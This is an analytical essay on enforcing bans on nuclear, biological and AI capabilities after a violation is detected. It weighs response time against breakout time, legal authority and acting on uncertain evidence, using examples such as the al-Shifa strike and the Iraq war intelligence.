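# From detection to intervention: the coercive capacity needed to stop violations

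## What has to happen after a violation is detected

Governments have been signing agreements to ban or limit dangerous weapons for more than a century. These agreements now cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and some researchers propose similar limits on the most powerful AI systems. Each agreement needs verification, which is how violations are discovered, and enforcement, which is everything that happens from then until the violation ends. Negotiators and scholars have given most of their attention to verification, and enforcement has a poor record.

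An *enforcer* is a state, coalition or international body that acts to stop a detected violation. An *intervention* is any action that physically stops the violation or takes away the means to commit it, from the seizure of a shipment to air strikes and occupation.

### Iklé's question

In 1960 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and much of the argument was over the technical question of whether anyone could reliably tell a hidden underground test from an earthquake. Fred Iklé, a strategist at the RAND Corporation who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought this left out the more important half of the problem. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection will not deter a potential violator unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh the gains. He made this argument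 to a wider public in January 1961, in a *Foreign Affairs* article titled "After Detection—What?"

*Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (2001), by Brad Roberts, sets out the reasoning of Iklé's article at length. A government that is thinking of cheating estimates how the other side would respond to a detected violation. Even near-certain detection will not deter it, Iklé wrote, if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". It might discourage a response by making one look dangerous, circumvent an embargo by finding other suppliers, or accept the penalty to get the weapon. Iklé therefore wanted planners to study how a violator could escape punishment as carefully as they studied how it could avoid detection.

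Simple arithmetic (not Iklé's own) shows how much deterrence depends on the response to a detected violation. Let *p* be the chance that inspectors catch a violation and *q* the chance that a caught violation meets an effective response. The violator gains *G* if there is no effective response; otherwise it forfeits the gain and suffers a loss *L*. On average, the violator benefits from cheating whenever (1 − *pq*)*G* is greater than *pqL*. With *p* at 95% and *q* at 10%, the loss must be about nine and a half times the gain to remove that benefit. Perfect inspection would lower the required loss only to nine times the gain. Raising *q* to 90% while *p* stays at 95% would lower it to about a sixth of the gain.

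Iklé expected little from responses short of military force. He thought world opinion was impotent, partly because people forget so quickly. He gave economic and political sanctions a role, but expected them to impress cautious governments more than adventurous ones, and he doubted that anyone would keep them up for long. The injured country usually has other business with the violator, which soon looks more promising than a quarrel over something already done. International organisations might help to sustain the will to punish, though a clever violator could also exploit their weaknesses. He concluded that sanctions were unlikely to work without military measures behind them.

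He divided the military measures into two kinds. *Restorative* measures bring back the situation that would have existed without an agreement. If one side tests in secret, for example, the other resumes testing. These measures leave a caught cheat no worse off than before the treaty, while an uncaught cheat gains an advantage. Iklé summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the arithmetic above, *L* is zero, so the expected gain from cheating is positive unless a response is certain.

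*Punitive* measures go further, leaving the violator in a worse military position than it started from. A violation ought to remove doubts about the violator's intentions, so the injured states give up negotiated restraint and build up their forces. This deters better, but it also requires the enforcers to make what Iklé called a double sacrifice, of money for defence and of safety from an arms race. The threat works only if the potential violator believes its opponents will make that sacrifice.

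Elected leaders have reasons not to announce a violation. Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator who opposed the SALT II arms treaty, restated Iklé's account of these reasons in a 1983 article. The national security adviser sent the article to President Reagan, and it is now in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's file *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983). Unless the violator confesses, a politician may doubt that the evidence will convince the public. He has also praised the treaty and will look foolish if it fails. If he announces a violation, he has to propose a more expensive and more frightening policy to make up for it, and it never seems a good time to accuse the other side while talks continue. Allies then treat one another's hesitation as a reason to hesitate themselves. Wallop was a partisan and used the argument to attack arms control in general, but none of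 these motives is specific to the Soviet case.

### What had changed by 2001

When Roberts returned to the question, Iraq and North Korea had been defying their disarmament obligations for about a decade. He counted nine differences between Iklé's world and his own, several of which helped the enforcers. The United States had joined more than thirty arms control measures, many with standing bodies to handle compliance disputes. The UN Security Council had become the last resort for the main treaties, and governments had learned to aim sanctions at particular companies. The American negotiator Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with helping to bring North Korea to its 1994 agreement to freeze its nuclear programme. Since the worst violators were now isolated states rather than a nuclear superpower, enforcers could at least consider attacking them.

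Other changes made the work harder. A nuclear test is a discrete event, but the treaties on chemical and biological weapons permit defensive work and forbid offensive work, and the line between the two can be unclear. American accusations had also lost credibility abroad. Allies remembered the Reagan administration's claim that Soviet proxies were using a toxic "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, which it never substantiated to their satisfaction. They also remembered the Sudanese pharmaceutical plant that the Clinton administration bombed as a suspected weapons site. Roberts also notes that some governments find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to act on it. He concluded that the problem had hardly changed, even though the setting had changed fundamentally. There were few examples of anyone restoring compliance except where the violator's regime had changed.

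Roberts's main addition to Iklé concerns which states will enforce a treaty. The injured party is obvious in a treaty between two rivals, but when a treaty has well over a hundred members, a violation may endanger a handful of neighbours and leave everyone else about as safe as before. Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which bars most states from nuclear weapons, took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members took little interest in Iraq's. Enforcement burdens such states and brings them no visible benefit. Some permanent members of the Security Council wanted to resume the oil trade with Iraq, and China disliked interference in other states' affairs on principle. The United States could act alone, and Roberts thought this might reassure its allies, but it would also increase resistance among the governments whose help it would need next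 time.

Later events in both of his test cases, North Korea and Iraq, did not vindicate the enforcers. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested its first nuclear device in 2006. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 and found that it had already got rid of nearly all its banned weapons. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, compare these cases with two older ones. By 1927, Britain and France had tired of enforcing Germany's disarmament after the First World War, and when Hitler openly repudiated it in 1935, they only protested. The one peaceful success among the four cases concerned a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, where a 1972 treaty with the United States did not allow it. The United States discovered the radar in 1983 and refused every compromise until Mikhail Gorbachev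 agreed in 1989 to demolish it.

Even this success took six long years and needed a new Soviet leader. In the other three cases, the violator generally had more at stake than the enforcers, and Koch and colleagues suspect that this imbalance matters most. They chose cases in which a state had cheated, so their sample cannot show how often fear of a response deters cheating. It is better evidence of what happens after a state cheats.

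### Punishing a violator and stopping one

All of Iklé's measures, including the punitive ones, try to influence the violator's decisions rather than physically stop the violation, for example by closing a test site. He was writing as the two superpowers approached the point where each could destroy the other, which ruled out attacking the violator. That leaves a gap for a technology that could kill millions in a single use, because a government willing to accept the penalty can continue, and once it has a working bomb, it may be able to deter others from imposing the penalty.

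In "The Diplomacy of Violence", the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished two uses of force. *Brute force* takes, holds, disarms or destroys a thing regardless of what its owner wants, and it succeeds when someone uses it and overcomes the opponent's strength. The *power to hurt* causes pain, or threatens to, so that the victim changes its behaviour. Schelling regarded this as a kind of bargaining, which works on the opponent's fears and succeeds best when the force is held in reserve. Unlike brute force, it also requires that the victim understand the demand, believe that compliance will spare it, and lose less by complying than by suffering the penalty.

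Prison can keep criminals off the streets or frighten people out of crime. Schelling observed that success at the first is measured by how many people are behind bars, and success at the second by how few have to be. Enforcement can likewise serve either purpose. An embargo on a state that enriches uranium and a threat to bomb its oil terminals both exploit the power to hurt. Bombing the enrichment plant is brute force, though it may also frighten the government.

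Enforcers of a ban on a catastrophic technology need more than brute force. "Brute force can only accomplish what requires no collaboration," Schelling wrote. Bombs can destroy a building, but they cannot make a government declare a hidden store of material or let inspectors interview its engineers. For those things the enforcer has to bargain, with threats or inducements, or else occupy the country and search it.

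### From alarm to proof

A successful intervention depends on a chain of six steps:

1. Alarm: a sensor, an inspector, a defector or an intelligence service picks up the first sign of a violation.
2. Confirmation: analysts rule out innocent explanations and establish who is responsible and where.
3. Decision: someone with the authority to order an intervention orders it.
4. Deployment: people and equipment get to where they can act.
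5. Effect: the intervention halts the forbidden activity or removes its means.
6. Proof: the enforcer establishes that the violation has ended and has not resumed elsewhere.

The *response time* runs from the first sign of a violation until the violation stops. It has to be shorter than the violator's *breakout time*, which runs from the decision to break the rule to the forbidden result, such as having enough material for one bomb. Some of the breakout time has already passed when the first sign appears, so the response has to fit within what remains.

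Even after a violation has stopped, failure to prove that it has can have serious consequences, as Iraq shows. Iraq destroyed most of its undeclared weapons soon after the 1991 Gulf War, but it did so without inspectors present and then obstructed them for years. Koch and colleagues recount that when the inspectors' work ended in 2003, they still could not confirm that significant quantities of munitions and chemical and biological agents had been eliminated. The American and British governments, among others, took this gap as a sign of large hidden stocks, which helped to bring on an invasion over a violation that had largely ended.

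### What the law allows

The decision step depends heavily on whether an attack would be preemptive or preventive. A *preemptive strike* is meant to forestall an attack that the striker believes is imminent; Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967 is the usual example. A *preventive strike* is meant to stop a capability that could become dangerous later, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Military enforcement of a technology ban will nearly always be preventive, because it aims to act before the weapon exists.

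The UN Charter forbids states from using force against one another, with two main exceptions. One is Article 51, which preserves the right of individual or collective self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures. A state that relies on this right must report to the Council immediately. The article does not mention attacks that have yet to happen, but many lawyers accept a strike against a plainly imminent attack. Few accept a preventive strike, made before an attack is imminent.

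The other exception, in Chapter VII, is wider. Article 39 allows the Council to act on any "threat to the peace", even if no attack has occurred. Under Article 41 it can order measures short of force, such as cutting trade and communications. Under Article 42 it can use air, sea or land forces if it considers that those measures have failed or would be inadequate, so it need not try sanctions first. In 1992 the five permanent members declared that they would treat the spread of weapons of mass destruction as a threat to the peace. A preventive strike can therefore be lawful if the Council authorises it, but any permanent member can veto the authorisation.

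### Force, speed and reach

An enforcer with legal authority also needs the physical means to stop a violation. It needs enough *force* to overcome the violator's guards and defences, enough *speed* to respond before breakout, and enough *reach* to get at the site of the violation, even if a border, a long distance or a mountain is in the way.

Suppose a treaty forbids the production of highly enriched uranium, which is uranium with at least 20% of the isotope U-235 (weapons usually use about 90%). A hypothetical state, Arden, begins making it in a tunnel and will have enough for a bomb in 42 days. On day 8, an inspector finds signs of it in a dust sample. Laboratories need ten days to confirm the result, the treaty's council debates for fourteen, aircraft take twelve more to move to bases within range, and the attack lasts a day. The attack therefore happens on day 45, three days after Arden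 has enough uranium for a bomb.

If the council halves its debate, the aircraft arrive on day 38, in time. But Arden's air defences may turn them back, in which case the enforcer lacks force. If the aircraft get through, their bombs penetrate only twenty metres of rock and the hall lies under eighty, so the enforcer lacks reach. If the violator had been a private company with two night watchmen, a few police officers could have closed the site, provided that the *host state*, the state where the site was located, was willing to send them. The enforcer might bring more aircraft and heavier bombs against Arden, but these take longer to assemble, which gives Arden time to move its uranium.

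## How fast an enforcer must act

A single inequality is enough to test any plan for intervention. Let *D* be the time from the violator's decision to break the rule until the first sign of a violation, and let *C*, *J*, *M* and *E* be the times that confirmation, decision, deployment and effect take after that. If *B* is the breakout time, the enforcer succeeds only when

*D* + *C* + *J* + *M* + *E* < *B*

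For Arden, the left side came to 8 + 10 + 14 + 12 + 1 = 45 days, and the breakout time was 42 days. When the inspector found the first sign, 34 days were left for the other four steps.

Some steps can overlap. If Arden's opponents had sent their aircraft forward on the day the council began its debate, the twelve-day deployment would have finished during the fourteen-day debate, and the attack would have come on day 33. But moving aircraft before anyone has decided to use them may warn the violator.

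An enforcer that meets the deadline on average can still often be late. Suppose the left side averages 35 days, with a standard deviation of ten days, and the deadline is 42 days. If the delays are normally distributed, the enforcer will be late about one time in four.

### Enriching uranium for a bomb

Natural uranium is about 0.7% U-235 and 99.3% the heavier isotope U-238. To enrich it, engineers turn it into a gas and spin it in centrifuges, which push the slightly heavier molecules outwards. One machine separates very little, so engineers link many into a *cascade*, each passing its slightly enriched gas to the next. The plant takes in feed and puts out product, which is richer in U-235, and waste, which is poorer in it.

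Enrichment engineers measure the effort in *separative work units*. MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001) gives the standard formulas. Let *F*, *P* and *W* be the masses of feed, product and waste in kilograms, and *f*, *p* and *w* the fractions of U-235 in each. No uranium disappears, so

*F* = *P* + *W* and *F* × *f* = *P* × *p* + *W* × *w*

The separative work is then

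*S* = *P* × V(*p*) + *W* × V(*w*) − *F* × V(*f*), where V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

The task needs equipment and energy in proportion to *S*, so dividing *S* by the daily output of a set of centrifuges gives the number of days it takes.

The calculation also needs an amount of material for one bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, uses a *significant quantity*. This is the approximate amount at which one cannot rule out that a bomb could be made, allowing for losses in manufacture. For highly enriched uranium it is 25 kg of U-235, or 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%.

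Suppose a state already holds uranium at 60% and lets its waste stream run at 20%:

- The balance equations give a feed of 27.8 × (0.9 − 0.2) / (0.6 − 0.2) = 48.6 kg, which leaves 20.8 kg of waste.
- V(0.9) is 1.758, V(0.2) is 0.832 and V(0.6) is 0.081.
- *S* is therefore 27.8 × 1.758 + 20.8 × 0.832 − 48.6 × 0.081, or about 62 units.

Iran Watch, a website that tracks Iran's weapons programmes, has estimated that a small secret plant with 1,044 of Iran's more advanced centrifuges would produce 12.68 units a day. At that rate, it would need about five days to produce 62 units. The centrifuges would fit into the area of two and a half basketball courts. A single cascade of 174 IR-6 machines, among the best that Iran has installed in quantity, would take about 20 days. The same number of first-generation IR-1 machines would take more than five months at the output given in Iran Watch's *Iran's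 Centrifuges* (2025). These are minimum times, which assume that the centrifuges are already installed and running well.

The time needed also depends on how much U-235 the operators leave in the waste. Stripping the waste down to 0.3% U-235 would reduce the feed needed to 42 kg but double the work to about 126 units. A violator with uranium to spare would accept richer waste to finish sooner.

The last stage of enrichment is short because most of the work is in the earlier ones. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include about seven of U-235. To reach 60%, a plant that lost no U-235 would have to remove about 988 atoms of U-238. To go from there to 90%, it would have to remove only four more. In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, the physicist John Holdren calculates that 97% of the work needed to reach 93% is already done when uranium is at 60%. The physicist Rob Goldston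 estimates that raising Iran's whole 60% stockpile to 90% would take about 1% of the work already done on it, which is consistent with a waste stream containing 20% U-235. Heinonen (2015), in *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, says that producing one significant quantity from natural uranium takes about 5,000 separative work units. The plant with 1,044 centrifuges would take 13 months to do that much.

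Specialists' estimates for real plants are similar. In March 2025, Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2025) judged in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* that Iran could make its first 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium at its Fordow plant in less than a week, and enough for seven bombs in three weeks. Sometimes an enforcer cannot estimate *B* at all. After Israel and the United States bombed Iran's plants that June, the Institute for Science and International Security (2025) stopped giving a breakout time because any figure would have depended on guesses about which centrifuges and stocks had survived.

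Holdren reports estimates that building a weapon takes between a month and a year once the enriched uranium is ready. An enforcer would be unwise to count on that time, because the violator can move a few dozen kilograms of uranium from a known plant to an unknown workshop, leaving the enforcer with no target.

### What the inspectors' schedule allows

The IAEA plans its inspections around a *conversion time*, the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb if it had already built and tested everything else. The agency estimates seven to ten days for highly enriched uranium metal and one to three weeks for highly enriched uranium in an oxide or other compound. For uranium below 20% enrichment, which would have to be enriched further, it estimates three to twelve months. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving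 Timely Detection* cites the agency's guidance that detection times should roughly match these conversion times.

The agency's standard *timeliness goals* are looser: one month for material that could go directly into a bomb, three months for such material in irradiated fuel, and one year for natural and low-enriched uranium. Inspectors could therefore meet the one-month goal and still discover that highly enriched uranium was missing only a week or more after the state had finished the metal parts. The goals also cover only *D* and allow no time for confirmation, a decision or an intervention.

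A state that expects inspectors every 30 days and needs five days for enrichment can start the morning after they leave and finish well before they return. Monthly visits work for a state that holds only low-enriched uranium, because its breakout takes months, but they give little protection once it has a stock of uranium enriched to 60%.

### Training a forbidden AI model

Some proposals to restrict AI rely on a *FLOP threshold*, a limit on the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer may use to train a model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations. The time a violator needs to reach such a limit is

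*T* = total operations / (chips × speed × utilisation)

Speed is the number of operations one chip can perform in a second, and utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves in practice, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, has a speed of roughly 10^15. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 such chips perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and reach the threshold in 250,000 seconds, or about three days. A thousand chips need about a month, and a hundred need more than nine months.

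These figures depend on how many operations it takes to train a dangerous model, which Scher and colleagues say nobody knows. If it took as many as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that they estimate used about 4 × 10^24, the 10,000 chips would need twelve days. Faster chips shorten the time, as do better training methods, which let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations. An enforcer who calculates *B* from last year's methods will therefore overestimate it.

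The effect step can be very short, since chips stop when someone cuts the power. But developers save copies of a model as they train it. If the enforcer cuts the power two days into a three-day run and misses a saved copy, anyone with that copy and similar chips can finish the run in a day. Similarly, uranium enriched to 60% stays enriched after the centrifuges stop, so anyone who resumes enriching it doesn't have to repeat the earlier work.

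### Containing an outbreak

With a banned pathogen, the forbidden result may be its release. Closing the laboratory afterwards does not end the danger, and the enforcer has to contain an outbreak that grows in proportion to its own size. If cases double every *d* days, the number after *t* days is

*N* = *N*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

where *N*₀ is the number at the start. When cases double weekly, each week of delay doubles the number of patients to isolate and contacts to trace. Ten weeks multiply it by about a thousand. When they double every two weeks, each week of delay adds about 41%.

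An outbreak has no fixed breakout time, but a health service must act before cases exceed what it can handle. Suppose its staff can trace the contacts of 200 patients, and there are ten patients today. If cases double every week, the service has just over four weeks. Doubling its staff would add only one week, and faster detection is usually a cheaper way to gain that week.

Natural outbreaks provide good data on how fast governments notice and respond. Frieden and colleagues proposed a target for this in 2021, called 7-1-7. It allows seven days to detect an outbreak after it emerges, one day to notify the authorities, and seven more to complete the early response, according to *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*. An outbreak that doubles weekly grows more than fourfold in those fifteen days, and the early response, which includes measures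 such as contact tracing, is only the first step in ending it.

Most outbreaks miss the 7-1-7 target. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *From 18 countries to yours* (2025) covers 148 outbreaks, of which 62% met the target for detection, 75% for notification and 47% for response, and about 28% met all three. Across 41 health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022, the median time to detection was six days, but the longest was 157. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026) draws on 1,680 outbreaks and finds no health system that meets the target every time. These records probably overstate the health services' performance because they omit outbreaks that nobody noticed.

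The Ebola epidemic that the Democratic Republic of Congo declared on 15 May 2026 shows how slow detection can be. Bagalwa and Banchereau (2026), in *WHO says Congo's fast-moving Ebola outbreak started months before it was declared*, report that genetic sequencing dated its start to February. Health workers had mistaken early cases for malaria or typhoid, and early tests looked for a more common type of Ebola virus. By 10 August the country had 4,200 confirmed cases and more than 1,900 deaths. The start date was still disputed a month later, according to allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (2026). If the outbreak began in February, it spread for 11 to 15 weeks before the declaration. If cases doubled every two weeks (an assumed rate), the outbreak would have grown between 45 and 160 times larger in that time.

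### How long real institutions take

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has one of the fastest inspection procedures in any arms treaty. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a *challenge inspection* of any site on the other's territory. The suspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. It then has up to 108 hours to bring them to the site, negotiate the site's boundary and let them in. The inspectors may monitor traffic leaving the site while they wait. The inspection may last 84 hours. The procedure can take eight and a half days from notice to finish, and the final report may take another 30 days.

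The 108 hours alone are four and a half days, which is longer than a three-day training run and almost as long as the five-day enrichment. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so there is also no record of how the procedure works in a real dispute.

The UN Security Council can decide quickly, but it has usually done so when the violation was already obvious. North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950, and two days later the Council recommended that members help repel the attack. It could do this because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings and so could not cast a veto. The Council imposed sanctions within five days of North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, but they came too late to prevent it.

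The UN Security Council has been slower to act against violations still in progress. An opposition group exposed Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, and the Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006, more than four years later.

Military intervention can take months even after an open invasion. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions four days later, but it did not authorise force until 119 days after the invasion, and it then gave Iraq until 15 January to withdraw. The air campaign began 168 days after the invasion. The United States and its allies needed much of that time anyway to move several hundred thousand troops to the Gulf.

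Smaller forces move faster. The US Army's 82nd Airborne Division keeps troops ready to start leaving within 18 hours of an order. In 2011, air strikes on Libya began from nearby bases and ships two days after the UN Security Council authorised them. UN peacekeepers deploy much more slowly. A UN panel in 2000 set a target of 30 days for simple missions and 90 for complex ones, and missions have often taken longer.

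Adding the fastest of these times gives an optimistic total of twelve and a half days: eight and a half for a challenge inspection, two for the Council and two for the first strike. This excludes detection and laboratory work. It would be fast enough to stop the single cascade, which takes 20 days, or the month-long run on a thousand chips, but not the plant with 1,044 centrifuges or the run on 10,000 chips. No real crisis has combined all three times, and the decisions on Korea and Libya followed attacks that the whole world could see.

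### Ways to buy time

An enforcer can satisfy the inequality either by shortening its own delays or by lengthening the violator's breakout time. All the available methods burden someone, often people who have broken no rule.

*Earlier tripwires* shorten *D*. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, developers would need approval and monitoring for any run above 10^22 operations. A run on 1,000 chips passes that point after seven hours, so an alarm there would sound almost a month before the run reached 10^24. Cameras and measuring instruments that report continuously from an enrichment plant similarly give earlier warning than monthly visits. But a lower tripwire catches more lawful activity, so inspectors need more staff, see more trade secrets and have more innocent anomalies to explain.

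*Smaller permitted stocks* lengthen *B*. Iran Watch estimates that the plant with 1,044 centrifuges would need 45 days to make fuel for five bombs from 60% uranium. Starting from 5% uranium it would need more than 15 months, and from natural uranium more than four years. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran used this effect. It limited enrichment and removed most of the partly enriched uranium from the country, which raised the estimated breakout time from two or three months to more than a year, according to the Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout*. A year would have been long enough even for the 168 days that passed before the Gulf War. (The American Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946 had already aimed for about a year's warning.)

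A state that accepts limits on uranium enrichment gives up part of a legal industry and has to rely on foreign suppliers. The limits give an enforcer more time to act, but only while the agreement holds. After the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, Iran installed more centrifuges and enriched uranium beyond the permitted level. For AI, the equivalent would be a limit on the number of chips anyone may run without monitoring. Training time is inversely proportional to the number of chips, so a limit a tenth as high would give the enforcer ten times as long, but it would also bring far more ordinary users under supervision.

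*Forces already in place* shorten *M*. American troops were stationed in Japan when the Korean War began, and the first 540 or so were fighting in Korea ten days after the invasion, but the North Koreans pushed them back within hours. A force small enough to keep permanently on alert may be too weak for the task, while a larger one costs a great deal to maintain in years when nothing happens and needs a government willing to host it. If the force is based near the suspected violator, that state may treat it as preparation for an attack and hide or fortify its sites. Permanent laboratories and tracing teams for disease are less provocative, and they have other work between epidemics.

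*Delegated authority* shortens *J*. Governments can agree in advance that an official or commander may act once certain conditions are met, without a new vote. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council vote against it within 12 hours. In the Security Council, by contrast, a single veto can block the use of force.

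States accepted the reversed rule for inspections because an unjustified visit does limited harm. Delegation is more dangerous when the action is harder to undo, because skipping two weeks of debate leaves less time for someone to find an innocent explanation. Treaty members could more easily give an official the power to stop a shipment or cut a data centre's electricity for a few days than the power to bomb it. These temporary measures would halt the suspected activity while members examined whether the evidence justified anything more drastic, provided the official knew where the site was and the host state let someone in to cut the power.

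## Deciding to act on uncertain evidence

Cutting the time for debate helps only if the alarm is correct. Most sites obey the rules, and even a good test sometimes flags a compliant one, so an alarm is often weaker evidence than it seems.

Suppose inspectors test 100,000 sites, of which one in 1,000 is violating a ban. Their test detects 99% of violators and clears 99% of innocent sites. It catches 99 of the 100 violators but also gives false alarms at 999 of the 99,900 innocent sites, so only about 9% of the 1,098 alarms are true.

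A second, equally accurate test of those 1,098 sites would flag 98 of the violators and about ten innocent sites, so about 91% of the sites flagged twice would be violators. This figure holds only if the two tests make their errors independently. If a contaminated laboratory caused the first false alarm, sending it another sample will probably cause a second.

The result also depends on where the inspectors look. If they test only sites they already suspect, and one in ten of those is violating, a single alarm is right about 92% of the time. An alarm is therefore much more informative when inspectors have good grounds for suspecting a site, but if their suspicion is unfounded, they will find a false alarm convincing.

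### A rule for intervening

How likely a violation must be before an enforcer intervenes depends on what is at stake. Let *v* be the probability of a violation, *H* the loss that a successful intervention would avert, *s* the chance that it succeeds, and *K* its cost. The enforcer pays *K* whether or not the accusation is true, and on average averts a loss of *v* × *s* × *H*. It should therefore act when

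*v* > *K* / (*H* × *s*)

Suppose a forbidden weapon would kill a million people, and an air strike would kill 1,000 and have an even chance of stopping it. Striking a violating site would save 500,000 lives on average, so the threshold for striking is a 1,000 / 500,000, or 0.2%, chance that the site is violating. A single alarm has a 9% chance of being true, which is well above the threshold, so the enforcer should strike even though ten out of eleven such strikes would hit innocent sites. If the weapon would kill ten million, the threshold falls to 0.02%. That is below the share of all sites that are violating, so the enforcer could bomb every site without testing any of them.

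According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney argued in November 2001 that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the United States should respond as if it were certain.

One objection is that anyone who imagines a large enough disaster can use this calculation to justify an attack on almost anyone. One reply is to accept that result, however unpleasant, because refusing to act on a small chance of an enormous loss will sometimes allow that loss to happen. A better reply is that the calculation leaves out most of the harm a strike could do. If there is a 1% chance that the strike starts a war that kills a million people, *K* rises from 1,000 to 11,000 and the threshold to 2.2%. If the chance is 5%, the threshold is just over 10%, and a single alarm no longer justifies the strike. *K* should also include the harm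 to the enforcer's credibility if it is wrong, and the chance that other states will seek weapons to protect themselves from similar mistakes.

The rule also compares only striking now and never striking, although the enforcer can often wait for a second test. In the example, a second test would spare 989 innocent sites but miss one more violator. Waiting is a poor option only when breakout is close, as with the plant that needs five days to enrich uranium for a bomb.

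These replies still leave the enforcer with a rough guess at *v*. Nobody has records of enough similar cases to calculate the chance that a particular government is hiding a weapons programme. An analyst who puts it at 1% could almost as reasonably have said 0.1% or 5%, and a government that wants to attack can choose the figure that suits it. That is a good reason to require a minimum standard of evidence for any use of force, however large the feared loss. Such a standard would mean accepting some risk of a disaster that an earlier strike might have prevented.

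Less drastic measures require less evidence, so evidence too weak to justify a bombing can still justify an inspection. Finkelstein (1962), in *Arms inspection*, similarly expected governments to need ample and unambiguous evidence before taking a dangerous step in response to a violation. But he thought that a government convinced by its own intelligence would act to defend itself whether or not the inspectors agreed.

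### The strike on al-Shifa

On 7 August 1998, al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. Thirteen days later, the US Navy fired cruise missiles at the group's camps in Afghanistan and at al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum, Sudan. American officials believed the plant was making an ingredient of the nerve agent VX with money from al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden.

The 9/11 Commission also examined this decision. The main physical evidence was a soil sample from near the plant, in which the CIA reported finding EMPTA, a chemical used to make VX. Mary McCarthy, the White House official responsible for intelligence programmes, at first warned that the government needed much better intelligence before seriously considering any action. Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, told the Commission that he had imagined sparing the plant and then seeing someone release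 nerve gas in the New York subway two weeks later. In the rule's terms, a very large *H* made up for an uncertain *v*. President Clinton did weigh the harm from bombing another proposed target, a tannery that bin Laden was thought to own, and removed it from the list because the strike would kill uninvolved people without hurting bin Laden much.

The evidence came from fewer independent sources than it seemed to. State Department officials thought they had independently reached a similar conclusion about VX in Sudan, but the Commission believed that they and the White House staff were probably relying on the same report. In April 2000 Clinton asked whether the CIA had chosen the wrong target. Clarke and McCarthy (2000), in *Response to the President Concerning the Al-Shifa Target*, sent Berger a draft reply that defended the strike. It cited a judgement that the plant belonged to the state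 arms company that ran Sudan's chemical weapons programme. The intelligence agencies had inferred this partly from the soil sample, so the sample and the company link were not fully independent evidence. The draft also acknowledged that American officials had not known who owned the plant when they bombed it.

The plant's owner, Salah Idris, commissioned his own tests in September 1998, the month after the strike. Rouhi (1999), in *Analytical credibility*, reports that European laboratories found neither EMPTA nor the chemical it breaks down into in samples from the ruins. EMPTA disappears quickly. When a laboratory added some to Sudanese soil, it recovered less than 2% after five days. The breakdown product probably lasts for years, so its absence is stronger evidence that EMPTA was never there. Idris had an obvious interest in the result, and his samples did not come from exactly the same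 place and time as the CIA's.

The Commission found that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment, although Clinton, Berger and others still defended the strike. They may have been right that al-Qaeda had worked on chemical weapons in Sudan, but wrong about the building that was hit. An article in The New York Review of Books argued that a former al-Qaeda member's court testimony partly confirmed that the group had done such work in Khartoum.

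The missiles killed one person, wounded eleven, and destroyed a major source of Sudan's medicines, including its standard malaria drug. Germany's ambassador at the time later called several tens of thousands of deaths from the shortage a reasonable guess. Even if the true number was far smaller, a calculation of *K* that counted only the people inside the plant would have missed most of the harm.

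The Commission thought that the doubts about al-Shifa, together with the failure to kill bin Laden and a domestic scandal around Clinton, probably influenced later decisions about using force against bin Laden, although Berger said he had felt no constraint. A strike on weak evidence may therefore have made it harder to act against a real threat.

### The evidence for the Iraq war

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. This was the main public argument for the invasion that the United States and Britain began the following March.

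Several important pieces of evidence were already in dispute. CIA analysts thought Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges, while specialists at the US Department of Energy correctly thought the tubes were for artillery rockets. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came mainly from one defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted he had lied. On 7 March 2003, the IAEA told the Security Council that documents describing an Iraqi uranium purchase from Niger were forgeries. By then, UN inspectors had been back in Iraq for over three months and had found no significant stocks of banned weapons.

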